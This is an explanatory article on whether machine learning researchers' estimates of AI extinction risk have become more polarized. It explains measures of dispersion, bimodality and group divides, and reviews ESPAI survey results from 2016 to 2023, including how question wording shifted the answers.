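# Have Machine Learning Researchers Become More Polarized on AI Extinction Risk?

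## What would count as polarization among researchers?

Today's AI systems are built with machine learning, a branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Machine learning researchers disagree about whether AI could lead to human extinction or something comparably bad, such as humanity permanently losing control of its future. Since 2016, several survey teams have asked them to estimate the probability of such an outcome. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts and its collaborators ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. With answers from several years, one can ask whether researchers' views have moved further apart, for example into two camps or according to what they study and who employs them.

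In public the disagreement looks enormous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. ("P(doom)" is the informal name for such an estimate.) In 2024 LeCun gave a figure below 0.01 percent. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, said 20 percent in 2023, which is more than two thousand times as high. Part of the gap comes from people answering different questions. In 2023, for example, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50 percent, but the chance of extinction at only about 20 percent. Differences of that size are far too small to explain a factor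 of two thousand.

Still, we can learn very little about a field of many thousands from the estimates of a few famous people. A debate organizer invites Yampolskiy and LeCun because they disagree. The debate would sound the same whether everyone else put the risk near 5 percent or half were close to Yampolskiy and half to LeCun. In *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996) criticized the same kind of inference in American politics. Senator Warren Rudman had watched Congress grow more partisan and concluded that the country must be polarizing too, and in June 1995, 86 percent of the public agreed that Americans had once had more in common. But when the three sociologists examined about twenty years of survey data on social issues, they found little general polarization, with abortion as the clearest exception. On their account, polarization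 is how far apart people's opinions are, which is separate from how rudely people express them. That distinction matters when reading Field's report that online debate about AI risk "has begun to turn tribal".

Some people fear that campaigning about extinction risk has hardened opposition among researchers who might otherwise have listened. Measuring whether researchers' views have split would be a first test of that fear, but a split alone would not show that the campaigning caused it.

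### Two samples with the same median

Survey reports usually summarize a few hundred or a few thousand probabilities with one or two numbers. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest, or halfway between the middle two if the number of answers is even. Percentiles extend this idea to other points in the ordering, so a quarter of the answers lie below the 25th percentile and three quarters lie below the 75th.

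Here are two invented samples of ten researchers, each giving the probability of an extinction-level outcome in percent:

- Sample A: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7, 8, 10, 15
- Sample B: 0, 0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 40, 50, 50, 60

Both samples have a median of 5, so reporting only the median would hide how much they differ. Nearly everyone in sample A thinks the risk is real and modest, while in sample B three people rule it out and four put it close to 50%. The means differ, at 6 and 21.1, but the mean also describes sample B poorly, since nobody in it gave an answer between 5 and 40. Percentiles describe the samples better. If the quartiles are taken as the median of each half, the 25th and 75th percentiles are 3 and 8 in sample A, and 0 and 50 in sample B.

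The median can stay at 5 percent from one survey to the next whether researchers' answers have changed a great deal or not at all.

### Four things that go by one name

"Polarization" can mean several different things about a set of opinions. DiMaggio and colleagues distinguish four senses. In *Understanding Polarization* (2017), Bramson, Grim and colleagues distinguish nine, which they present as a starting point. They show that for any two of the nine, opinions can change so that polarization rises in one sense while it stays the same or falls in the other. The four senses, with a few refinements from the nine, are enough to organize the evidence from surveys of researchers.

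**Dispersion** is how widely answers vary. It is usually measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance of an answer from the mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation. The standard deviation is 4.0 percentage points in sample A and 24.1 in sample B. Bramson and colleagues distinguish dispersion from spread, which they define as the highest opinion minus the lowest. The public quarrel between Yampolskiy and LeCun is evidence about spread. If a thousand people answer 5 percent and one answers 99, the spread is close to its maximum even though all but one of them agree.

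When the answers are small probabilities, a rising average can look like growing disagreement. If everyone in sample A doubled their answer, perhaps after an impressive new model came out, the standard deviation would also double, from 4 to 8 points, even though everyone had moved in the same direction and by the same factor. Deference to colleagues can make disagreement look smaller. In 2024, Hinton gave above 50 percent as his independent impression and 10 to 20 percent as his estimate all things considered. If many researchers report the second kind of figure, which takes colleagues' views into account, their answers will be closer together than their own readings of the evidence are.

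**Bimodality** means that answers gather around two separate peaks with few between them, which is what most people picture when they hear "two camps". DiMaggio and colleagues care about it because it leaves few people in the middle who can broker between the extremes. The peaks do not have to be far apart. If every researcher answered either 4 or 8 percent, the answers would be bimodal but have very little dispersion, while answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent would have a lot of dispersion but no camps. In the American data, voters' views across all the social issues combined became less dispersed over the two decades, but their distribution also became slightly flatter as people moved away from the center of the narrowing range.

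Polarization also depends on the relative size of the groups, which Bramson and colleagues call size parity. By this measure, a society becomes more polarized when a fringe grows from 1 percent of the population to a third, even if nobody's position becomes more extreme. A small cluster of researchers who put the risk of extinction at 90 percent would technically be a second peak, but few people would describe the field as split in two because of it.

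**Group divide** is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. The groups are defined independently of the answers, such as academics and company staff, or people who study safety and people who study computer vision. Suppose two researchers at AI companies ("labs") answer 10 and 20 percent, and two academics answer 0 and 10 percent. The group averages are 15 and 5 percent, and group membership explains half of the variation.

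1. The overall mean is 10. The four answers differ from it by 0, 10, 10 and 0, so the squared distances add up to 200.
2. The lab mean is 15 and the academic mean is 5. Replace each person's answer with their group's mean, and each of the four is 5 points from the overall mean, which gives 4 × 25 = 100.
3. The between-group share of variance is 100/200, or one half. The other half is disagreement among colleagues in the same kind of job.

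The 10-point difference between the group means doesn't show how much people within each group disagree. If the labs had answered 14 and 16 and the academics 4 and 6, the difference would still be 10 points, but the share would be 96 percent, and you could predict someone's answer almost exactly from where they worked. If the labs had answered 0 and 30 and the academics 0 and 10, the difference would be the same but the share would be only one sixth. DiMaggio and colleagues similarly argue that two groups clash as groups only if each is fairly united, because otherwise no one can speak for either. They therefore track the distribution of opinion inside each group as well as the gap between averages.

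In small samples, group membership can appear to explain much of the variance by chance. If the four original answers are split into two pairs at random, the split explains a third of the variance on average. With a thousand respondents in two random groups, the average is about a tenth of a percent, so the problem is negligible in a big survey. It returns when someone divides that survey into twenty subfields with a dozen people in each.

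**Issue alignment** is how well a person's answer on one question predicts their answers on others, so it can't be measured with a single question about extinction. To show why it belongs on the list, DiMaggio and colleagues, who call it constraint, imagine a society where everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks which extreme by flipping a coin. Opinion on each issue would be as dispersed and bimodal as possible, but no lasting factions could form, because people who agreed on one issue would be as likely as not to disagree on the next. They expect that such a society would have gridlock but no civil strife.

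Their measure is Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variance of people's summed answers with the variances of the separate answers. For k questions it equals k/(k−1) × (1 − the sum of the separate variances / the variance of the sum). For two questions with equal variances, alpha is 0 if the answers are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly positively correlated. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, define polarization itself as rising correlation between attitudes on different issues, because the variance measure had shown no increase among Americans over two or three decades while partisanship seemed to have grown. Evans (2003), in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, had added newer survey years to the 1996 analysis and again found little sign of a general increase. Whether Americans had polarized depended in part on which of the four things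 was measured.

The same confusion can arise with AI researchers. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and reports that they "cluster into two viewpoints", AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. In the survey, people who think that catastrophic risks are overstated also tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own and that we can always switch them off. That is issue alignment, and it does not show that the experts form two separate groups with few people in between. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with a mean of 3.13 and a standard deviation of 1.19. An even spread over the five options would give a standard deviation of 1.41, and an even split between 1 and 5 would give 2. The reported figures are consistent with either two mild peaks at 2 and 4 or one broad peak in the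 middle.

### Measuring two peaks

One way to look for two camps is to chart researchers' answers. That works for a single chart, but people may disagree about what they see, so statisticians have tried to measure the chart's shape with a number.

DiMaggio and colleagues use kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distances from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. They subtract 3 so that a bell curve scores zero. Sharply peaked opinion then scores above zero, flat opinion scores below zero, and an even split between two poles scores −2. This worked reasonably well for American attitudes on a fixed scale, but it is badly misleading when the camps are unequal. If nine in ten researchers answer 5 percent and the rest answer 90 percent, the kurtosis is about +5, which would usually be interpreted as a strong consensus.

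The bimodality coefficient repairs this by bringing in skewness, a measure of lopsidedness (the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation):

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Kurtosis here is the ordinary version, which equals 3 for a bell curve. It is always at least skewness² + 1, and equals that only when every answer takes one of two values. The coefficient therefore has a maximum of 1, which the nine-to-one example reaches. A perfectly even spread scores 5/9, about 0.556, and researchers conventionally read anything higher as a hint of two peaks. *Good things peak in pairs* (Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues, 2013) traces the formula to a 1990 software manual, which listed it under "Miscellaneous Formulas".

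Skewness raises the coefficient whether or not there is a second peak. Pfister and colleagues constructed a set of 100 answers with one obvious peak and a long tail, and its coefficient was above the threshold and higher than that of a similar set with two peaks. Estimates of extinction risk are skewed in the same way, with many answers close to zero and a tail running up toward 100%.

The gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative, shows the problem precisely. A number called the shape, k, controls how strongly the curve piles up near zero. The squared skewness is 4/k and the kurtosis is 3 + 6/k. When k = 0.5, these are 8 and 15, so the coefficient is 9/15 = 0.6. An analyst using the 5/9 rule would conclude that there were two camps, even though the curve has a single peak at zero and falls steadily from there. For any k, the coefficient is (4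 + k)/(3k + 6), which exceeds 5/9 whenever k is below 1. Answers to a question about extinction could plausibly follow a gamma distribution with k = 0.5 and a mean of 10 percent, which has a median of about 4.5 percent.

Whether the coefficient classifies samples A and B as bimodal depends on the formula. Under the simple formula, sample A scores 0.59 and sample B 0.89, so both count as bimodal. With the small-sample correction that Pfister and colleagues give, the scores fall to 0.39 and 0.54, and neither sample counts as bimodal. They recommend using the coefficient alongside a second test, trusting it mainly when the two agree, and looking at the chart when they don't.

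The second test is the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) proposed in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It uses the cumulative curve, which gives the share of people who answered x or less for each probability x.

1. Draw the cumulative curve for the sample. Where many people gave similar answers it climbs steeply, and where nobody answered it is flat.
2. Consider what one peak implies. The curve must get steeper and steeper up to the peak and then level off. Two peaks give a climb, a flat stretch and a second climb, which no single-peaked curve can follow.
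3. Among all possible single-peaked curves, find the one that stays closest to the sample. The largest vertical gap that remains is the dip. In symbols, it is the minimum over single-peaked curves G of the maximum over x of |F(x) − G(x)|, where F is the sample's curve.
4. Compare that dip with the dips of many random samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which is the single-peaked shape hardest to tell apart from a two-peaked one. If the observed dip is larger than 95 percent of those, reject the idea of a single peak.

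If half of researchers answered 0 percent and half answered 100 percent, the dip statistic would be 0.25, its maximum. Skewness alone does not raise it, because a distribution that peaks at zero and has a long tail still has only one peak.

Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025) show in *Z-Dip* that in very large samples, a trivial bump is enough for the dip test to reject a single peak. When they tested two nearly identical-looking distributions, the test rejected a single peak for the one with 100,000 answers but not for the one with 1,000. They propose restating the dip as the number of standard deviations above what a flat distribution would give, with 1.85 as the cutoff. This makes the cutoff comparable across sample sizes, but the score of a truly two-peaked distribution still grows with the square root of the sample size. In their simulations, the same mixture, with 70 percent of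 the answers in one hump and 30 percent in the other, scored 5.5 on average in samples of 20 to 50 and 67 in samples above 1,000. Comparing a small early survey with a large later one this way could therefore show a twelvefold rise in polarization in a population that had not changed. To avoid this, they draw repeated random subsets of equal size, such as 100 answers, and average the scores.

### Round numbers and zeros

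People usually give probabilities as round numbers such as 5, 10 or 50 percent, and hardly ever 13. This rounding can distort the dip test. When many people give the same answer, the survey's cumulative curve jumps, but a single-peaked curve can jump only at its peak. At any other jump, a single-peaked curve must differ from the survey's curve by at least half the jump's height. So if 10 percent of a survey's respondents answer exactly 5 and another 10 percent answer exactly 10, the dip is at least 0.05, however many people take part. A bound that Di Martino and colleagues use implies that a sample of 1,000 from a smooth, single-peaked distribution has a dip above 0.043 at most one time in twenty. The test would therefore reject a single peak in a survey of that size because of rounding, even if the respondents were not divided into camps.

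Standard software does not protect against this by default. The p-values that Maechler describes in *dip.test* come from the continuous flat distribution, in which no two people give the same answer. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2018), in *multimode*, warn that repeated values have important effects on a closely related statistic (exactly twice the dip), and their program adds a little random noise to separate the ties. The noise extends only half the smallest distance between two different answers, so if one respondent wrote 0 and another 0.1, it moves each answer by at most 0.05 percentage points, and the answers at 50 still form a spike. On smooth data, they find that the dip test has the opposite fault. It is extremely conservative and so tends to miss real second peaks. A fairer benchmark for this kind of survey would be a simulated single-peaked population whose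 members round their answers the way researchers do.

Measured polarization also depends on the scale used. On a percentage scale, the difference between 0.01 percent and 1 percent is barely visible, even though the second estimate is a hundred times the first. Many analysts therefore convert a probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale 50 percent becomes 0, 10 percent becomes −2.2, 1 percent becomes −4.6 and 0.1 percent becomes −6.9, so tenfold differences between small probabilities are about the same size. Using log-odds also removes most of the doubling problem, because doubling small answers shifts them all by nearly the same amount and barely changes their dispersion.

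An answer of zero has no finite log-odds, though, so the analyst has to either drop the zeros, which excludes the most skeptical people in the survey, or replace them with a small number. In sample B, the division into camps depends on that number. If each zero is replaced with 0.5 percent, the widest gap is between the people who said 5 and the person who said 40, which gives six low answers and four high ones. If 0.01 percent is used instead, the widest gap is between the zeros and the person who said 1, which gives three people who dismiss the risk and seven who, to some degree, do not.

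A respondent who puts the chance of extinction at zero may think it impossible, may have rounded down from 0.3 percent, or may have found the question silly, and no statistic can show which. Answers of 50 percent are also ambiguous, because some people give that number when they do not know. Other evidence is needed to show that a peak at either number represents a group of researchers who share a view.

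### What each kind would look like over time

A population can be polarized, with opinions far apart at one moment, or polarizing, with opinions moving apart. Either can happen without the other. For example, a field may have been split since it was first surveyed, without the split growing wider. Showing that opinions have moved apart takes at least two surveys, and it matters a good deal who answers the later one.

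A repeated cross-section puts the same question to a new sample each time, while a panel returns to the same people. The big American surveys that DiMaggio and colleagues analyzed are cross-sections, so they can show that the distribution of opinion has changed, but not that anyone changed their mind. This is a serious limitation in machine learning, where new people enter the field so quickly. If newcomers hold different views from established researchers, dispersion grows even if every individual's opinion stays the same. A panel can separate the effect of newcomers from changes in individual opinion, but people drop out, and those who stay may be the ones who care most about the subject.

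DiMaggio and colleagues took some precautions that also apply here. They compared variance and kurtosis only between questions whose answer scale had stayed the same. They left out "don't know" answers, then checked whether these had become more common, since the remaining answers look more divided when moderates stop answering. The share of "don't know" answers changed significantly on six of 35 items and rose on five of those six. Each of their trends rested on only six to fifteen surveys, compared with four for ESPAI, so they accepted a looser standard of significance than usual.

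| Kind of polarization | What successive surveys would show | What could produce the same pattern without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | The 25th and 75th percentiles move apart, on the percentage scale and in log-odds | Everyone's answer rises by the same factor (percentage scale only); moderates stop answering |
| Bimodality | Answers in the middle become rarer while a peak on each side grows, even after allowing for rounding | More people write 0 or 50; the later survey is much larger |
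| Group divide | Employer or subfield explains a growing share of the variance | Finer groups with fewer people in each |
| Issue alignment | A researcher's probability of extinction predicts their other answers better than it used to | The later survey asks questions that resemble each other more closely |

A rise in the group divide is the hardest of these to interpret, because it can happen without anyone changing their opinion. Take the four researchers from earlier, who answered 0, 10, 10 and 20. Suppose that in the first survey the labs employ the two who answered 0 and 20, and the universities employ the two who answered 10. Both groups average 10, so employer explains none of the variance. Then the lab researcher who answered 0 swaps jobs with one of the academics. If everyone gives the same answer in the next survey, the labs have 10 and 20, the universities have 0 and 10, and employer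 explains half of the variance.

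## What have machine learning authors answered since 2016?

Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at a few large annual conferences. For each round of ESPAI, AI Impacts and its collaborators list the people who published at a leading conference the year before, find as many email addresses as they can and write to each person individually. The series measures only the opinions of these people, the ML authors. It gives a doctoral student with one accepted paper the same weight as the head of a famous laboratory, and it excludes engineers who have never published.

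Participants fill in an online questionnaire that takes about 15 minutes. The organizers have more questions than fit into that time, so the software gives each person a random selection. This can leave few answers to a particular question. In 2022, for example, only 149 of the 738 participants answered the most direct question about extinction.

### Dividing 100 percent among five futures

In an earlier survey, run in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, kept the term for the first ESPAI but used a much more demanding definition, under which HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than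 human workers. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), they changed the definition partly because they feared that people in earlier surveys had pictured a fairly modest machine. The change matters for risk as well as for dates, since a machine that outperforms people at every task could do far more harm, or good, than one that can do most jobs.

In May and June 2016, the team wrote to 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. Of the 352 who responded, 82 percent worked in academia, and the median career length was six years.

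The organizers asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among five possibilities for its overall long-run effect on humanity. The best was "extremely good", with "rapid growth in human flourishing" as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The three in between were "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad". The organizers did not ask about extinction separately. For the extremely bad outcome, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent.

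That 5 percent is conditional on HLMI existing, so it leaves out any doubt about whether HLMI will ever come. A researcher who thinks HLMI has a 10 percent chance of ever existing, and a 50 percent chance of causing extinction if it does, should answer 50 percent, even though they put the overall chance of extinction through HLMI at only 5 percent.

Extinction is also only an example of an extremely bad outcome. Some respondents may have been thinking of a permanent worldwide dictatorship, or a collapse that humanity survives. The question sets no deadline, so a catastrophe in fifty years counts the same as one in five thousand. Since the five numbers must add up to 100, anyone who raises the probability of the worst outcome has to lower another.

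### A lower figure in 2019

Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, ran a follow-up with other colleagues in 2019 and published the results in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*. The team wrote to 2,652 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS in 2018, and 524 took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 2019 respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a median probability of 2 percent, less than half the 2016 figure.

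At face value, ML authors had become less worried, then more worried again by 2022, when the median was back at 5. But Zhang's team had reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with the other surveys. The definition matters especially here because all five outcomes are outcomes of HLMI, so changing it changes the event respondents are judging, even if the outcomes' labels stay the same.

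The difference is also smaller than it looks. From "extremely good" to "on balance bad", the 2019 medians were 20, 27, 16 and 10 percent, compared with 20, 25, 20 and 10 in 2016. And people who answer in round numbers often choose between 2 and 5, so a slight shift in opinion or a slight change in wording could take the median from one to the other. (Zhang's team also put the original questions to some of the 2016 respondents, which allows a fairer comparison for that group.)

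### Asking about extinction directly

AI Impacts used the 2016 wording again in the summer of 2022. The team randomly selected half of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, contacted about 4,271 of them and received 738 responses, some incomplete. The median probability for "extremely bad" was again 5 percent, but the mean was now 14 percent.

To find out what people had in mind when they put weight on that outcome, the organizers also gave some respondents one of two new questions:

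- **Any cause:** What is the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction", or else a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species"? The median was 5 percent and the mean 15.7.
- **Loss of control:** What is the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes either of those two outcomes? The median was 10 percent and the mean 20.5.

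Neither question asks respondents to assume HLMI, so they could allow for the possibility that very advanced AI never arrives. The questions also cover more than extinction, because "disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose any say in what happens to them. The second question has the higher median even though it describes only one way the outcome in the first could happen. However, different people answered the two questions, and the gap could come from chance or from the wording.

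In October 2023 the team expanded the survey to three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and offered $50 for taking part. With 2,778 respondents, it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to that point. The team repeated both direct questions and gave a third group the any-cause question with the words "within the next 100 years" added.

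Inviting people from four more venues could have changed the results even if nobody had changed their mind. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not, and found them similar. The two groups' forecasts for HLMI, for instance, differed by about three months. However, their comparison table covers forecast dates but not the extinction questions.

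The table below collects the results. The figures for the direct questions come from the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and match those in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Year | Venues | Invited | Took part | Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 352 | Given HLMI, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 355* | 5% | 9% |
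| 2019 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2,652 | 524 | Same label, different definition of HLMI | – | 2% | – |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,271 | 738 | Given HLMI, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| 2022 | | | | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause: "future AI advances" | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| 2022 | | | | Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control: "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
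| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 | 2,778 | Given HLMI, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| 2023 | | | | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| 2023 | | | | Extinction or disempowerment, loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2023 | | | | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

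\*This is the number of answers that Grace (2017) charts in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. It is slightly higher than the paper's count of respondents.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its *FAQ* on methods described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, but they do not appear to have been published by early December 2026, so the newest published answers in the series are more than three years old.

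### Steady medians, moving means

The median probability that ML authors gave to the worst outcome was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the mean rose from 9 percent in 2016 to 14 percent in 2022 and fell back to 9 percent in 2023. The next table shows all five outcomes in percent, written as median/mean.

| Outcome of HLMI | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20 / 27 | 20 / – | 10 / 24 | 10 / 23 |
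| On balance good | 25 / 30 | 27 / – | 20 / 26 | 25 / 29 |
| More or less neutral | 20 / 20 | 16 / – | 15 / 18 | 20 / 21 |
| On balance bad | 10 / 14 | 10 / – | 10 / 17 | 15 / 18 |
| Extremely bad | 5 / 9 | 2 / – | 5 / 14 | 5 / 9 |

Each year's means add up to 100, apart from rounding. The medians don't have to, because a different respondent can be in the middle for each outcome. In 2022 the medians add up to only 60.

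Most of the rise in the mean between 2016 and 2022 seems to come from a small group who gave very high answers. According to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), the share of respondents who put the chance of the worst outcome at 50 percent or more rose from 3 to 9 percent. If the extra six people in every hundred answered 70 percent on average, and would previously have answered 5 percent, they alone would raise the mean by 0.06 × 65, or about 4 of the 5 percentage points.

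Chance differences in who was sampled are unlikely to explain either the rise or the fall. The standard error, the usual measure of such differences, is larger when answers are more spread out. For a mean of 14 percent, answers would be most spread out if 14 percent of people wrote 100 and everyone else wrote 0. Even if the answers had been that extreme in every survey, the standard error would be about 2.1 points for the change between 2016 and 2022, less than half of the rise, and about 1.6 points for the change between 2022 and 2023, less than a third of the fall. The real answers were less extreme, so the true standard errors are smaller.

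Still, the fall in 2023 probably doesn't mean researchers had become less worried about extinction, because there was no such fall on the direct questions. The mean went from 15.7 to 16.2 percent on the any-cause question and from 20.5 to 19.4 percent on the loss-of-control question. Both changes are less than half a standard error. The 2022 groups were small enough that a real change of three or four points could have gone unnoticed, but a five-point fall on the any-cause question would be hard to reconcile with these figures. The fall on the five-outcome question may be partly due to a change in who answered it, since about three quarters of participants did in 2022 and 97 percent did in 2023.

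Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability that ML authors gave to an "extremely good" outcome from HLMI fell from 20 to 10 percent, while the mean fell only from 27 to 24 percent. So the typical ML author became less hopeful about HLMI in those years, even though the median for the worst outcome stayed at 5 percent.

The median probability for the worst outcome is hard to shift because so many respondents answer exactly 5 percent. AI Impacts points out that in 2023 someone at the 47.5th percentile would still have answered 5 percent. When the median does move, it is likely to jump. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 10 percent or more, so if another 3 percent of respondents had done so, the published median would have doubled to 10 percent. By 2023 that share had fallen to 38 percent, and the published median was still 5 percent.

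Other medians have been just as steady. In all three ESPAI surveys with published results, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty.

### HLMI came 13 years closer

The forecasts for when HLMI will arrive changed much more. To produce an overall forecast, the organizers get three points from each respondent, such as the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. They fit a gamma curve to each person's points, average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. In 2023 it was 2047. (AI Impacts originally gave the 2022 result as 2059, but Grace and colleagues explain that small changes to their code and data cleaning shifted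 it slightly.)

Chance cannot easily explain a change of that size. Grace and colleagues tested it using the respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities. After excluding the most extreme answers, they found that the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. The organizers ask a separate group when machines will be able to do every human occupation, and that forecast moved from 2164 to 2116. Forecasts for specific tasks changed less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year.

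In the fourteen months between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many people signed two widely publicized open letters about AI safety. One might have expected estimates of extinction risk to rise, since researchers who expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner also expect less time to make it safe.

The forecast date comes from an average of all respondents' curves, so it is fairer to compare it with the means of the risk questions than with their medians. But the means of the two direct questions barely moved either.

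The earlier dates for HLMI are compatible with the steady risk estimates. Respondents answer the five-outcome question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, and none of the risk questions that appeared in both surveys has a deadline. A researcher could therefore move their HLMI forecast 13 years earlier without changing their answers to those questions. Earlier arrival should, however, raise answers to the question about the next 100 years at least a little, because more of the danger would fall within that period. AI Impacts first asked that question in 2023. If the organizers repeated it in 2024, the unpublished results will be the first to show whether those answers have risen.

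## How much do wording and answer format change the answers?

A researcher who puts the risk at 5 percent might have answered 1 or 20 percent if the question had used different wording or a different answer format. Survey researchers call this a framing effect. If it moves everyone's answer about equally, it changes how worried researchers look but not how divided they look. If it moves only some answers, it can make a united field look split or hide a real split.

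AI Impacts found framing effects in early rounds of ESPAI and has kept several versions of its main questions ever since. The survey software assigns the versions at random, so any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be chance must come from the questions.

### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023 each respondent saw only one of the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment: any cause, loss of control, or any cause within 100 years.

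| Question (2023) | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 points | 47% |
| Loss of control | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 points | 51% |
| Any cause, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 41% |

As in 2022, the loss-of-control question had the higher median, even though it covers only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. After the 2022 survey, AI Impacts suggested that this might be due to chance or to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Chance was a reasonable explanation then, since the means differed by 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.7. But in 2023, with far more respondents, the loss-of-control mean was again higher, by 3.2 points with a standard error of 1.2. Pooling the two years gives a difference of about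 3.5 points, more than three standard errors, so the wording probably does affect the answers.

The difference between asking about any cause and asking about loss of control is much smaller than the medians suggest, because so many people give round answers. In 2023, 47 percent answered 10 or more for any cause, which made the median 5 percent, and 51 percent did for loss of control, which made it 10 percent. The difference between those shares is less than two standard errors. The blogger thezvi makes this point about round answers in *AI Impacts Survey* and puts the "real" median at about 8 percent. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. If people whose true estimate is just under 7.5 percent round down to 5 and people just above it round up to 10, the underlying median is slightly below 7.5 percent for any cause and slightly above it for loss of control.

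The difference in means still needs an explanation. thezvi suggests the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate a detailed story as more likely than a broader event that includes it. In that case, the loss-of-control answers are too high. Alternatively, the mention of losing control may remind respondents of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked, which would mean the any-cause answers are too low. Some people may also have misread the question and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control. To tell these explanations apart, the organizers would have to ask respondents what they had in mind.

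Adding the 100-year deadline lowered the answers modestly, as one would expect. The share answering 10 percent or more fell by six points, about two and a half standard errors, and the mean fell by 1.8 points. The effect may be modest because respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century, which would fit their forecast of HLMI by 2047, or because many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

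The standard deviations, 22.2 and 23.0 points, show no sign that adding a deadline also split the answers. It could have done so if researchers who expect advanced AI only in the 22nd century had answered close to zero while those who expect it soon answered as before.

These differences are all small compared with the disagreement among people who read the same wording. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzed the researchers' answers to compare them with those of chatbots and similar systems. The middle 90 percent of researchers' answers to the any-cause question ranged from 0 to 70 percent. If we apply the group-divide measure to the three versions of the question, treating each as a group, the version a person received explains only about 0.6 percent of the variance in the 2023 answers.

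The five-outcome question, which all respondents were also supposed to answer, produced a larger gap in 2023. The mean for an "extremely bad" outcome was 9 percent, compared with 16.2 percent for any cause, even though the organizers told people to assume that HLMI would exist and allowed for terrible outcomes other than extinction or disempowerment. Both medians were 5 percent, so most of the difference lies in the higher answers. One possible reason is that people who must divide 100 percent among five outcomes have less room for a very high answer to any one of them. If so, the format reduces the number of very high answers, which is where one would look for a worried camp. But in 2022 the two means were 14 and 15.7 percent, a difference that chance could explain, so the format does not always have this effect.

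### Every task or every job

Wording matters far more for forecasts of when AI will overtake human workers. The HLMI question asks about every task, while a separate group is asked about every occupation, which the organizers call full automation of labor. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The two dates should be close together, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, but the gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

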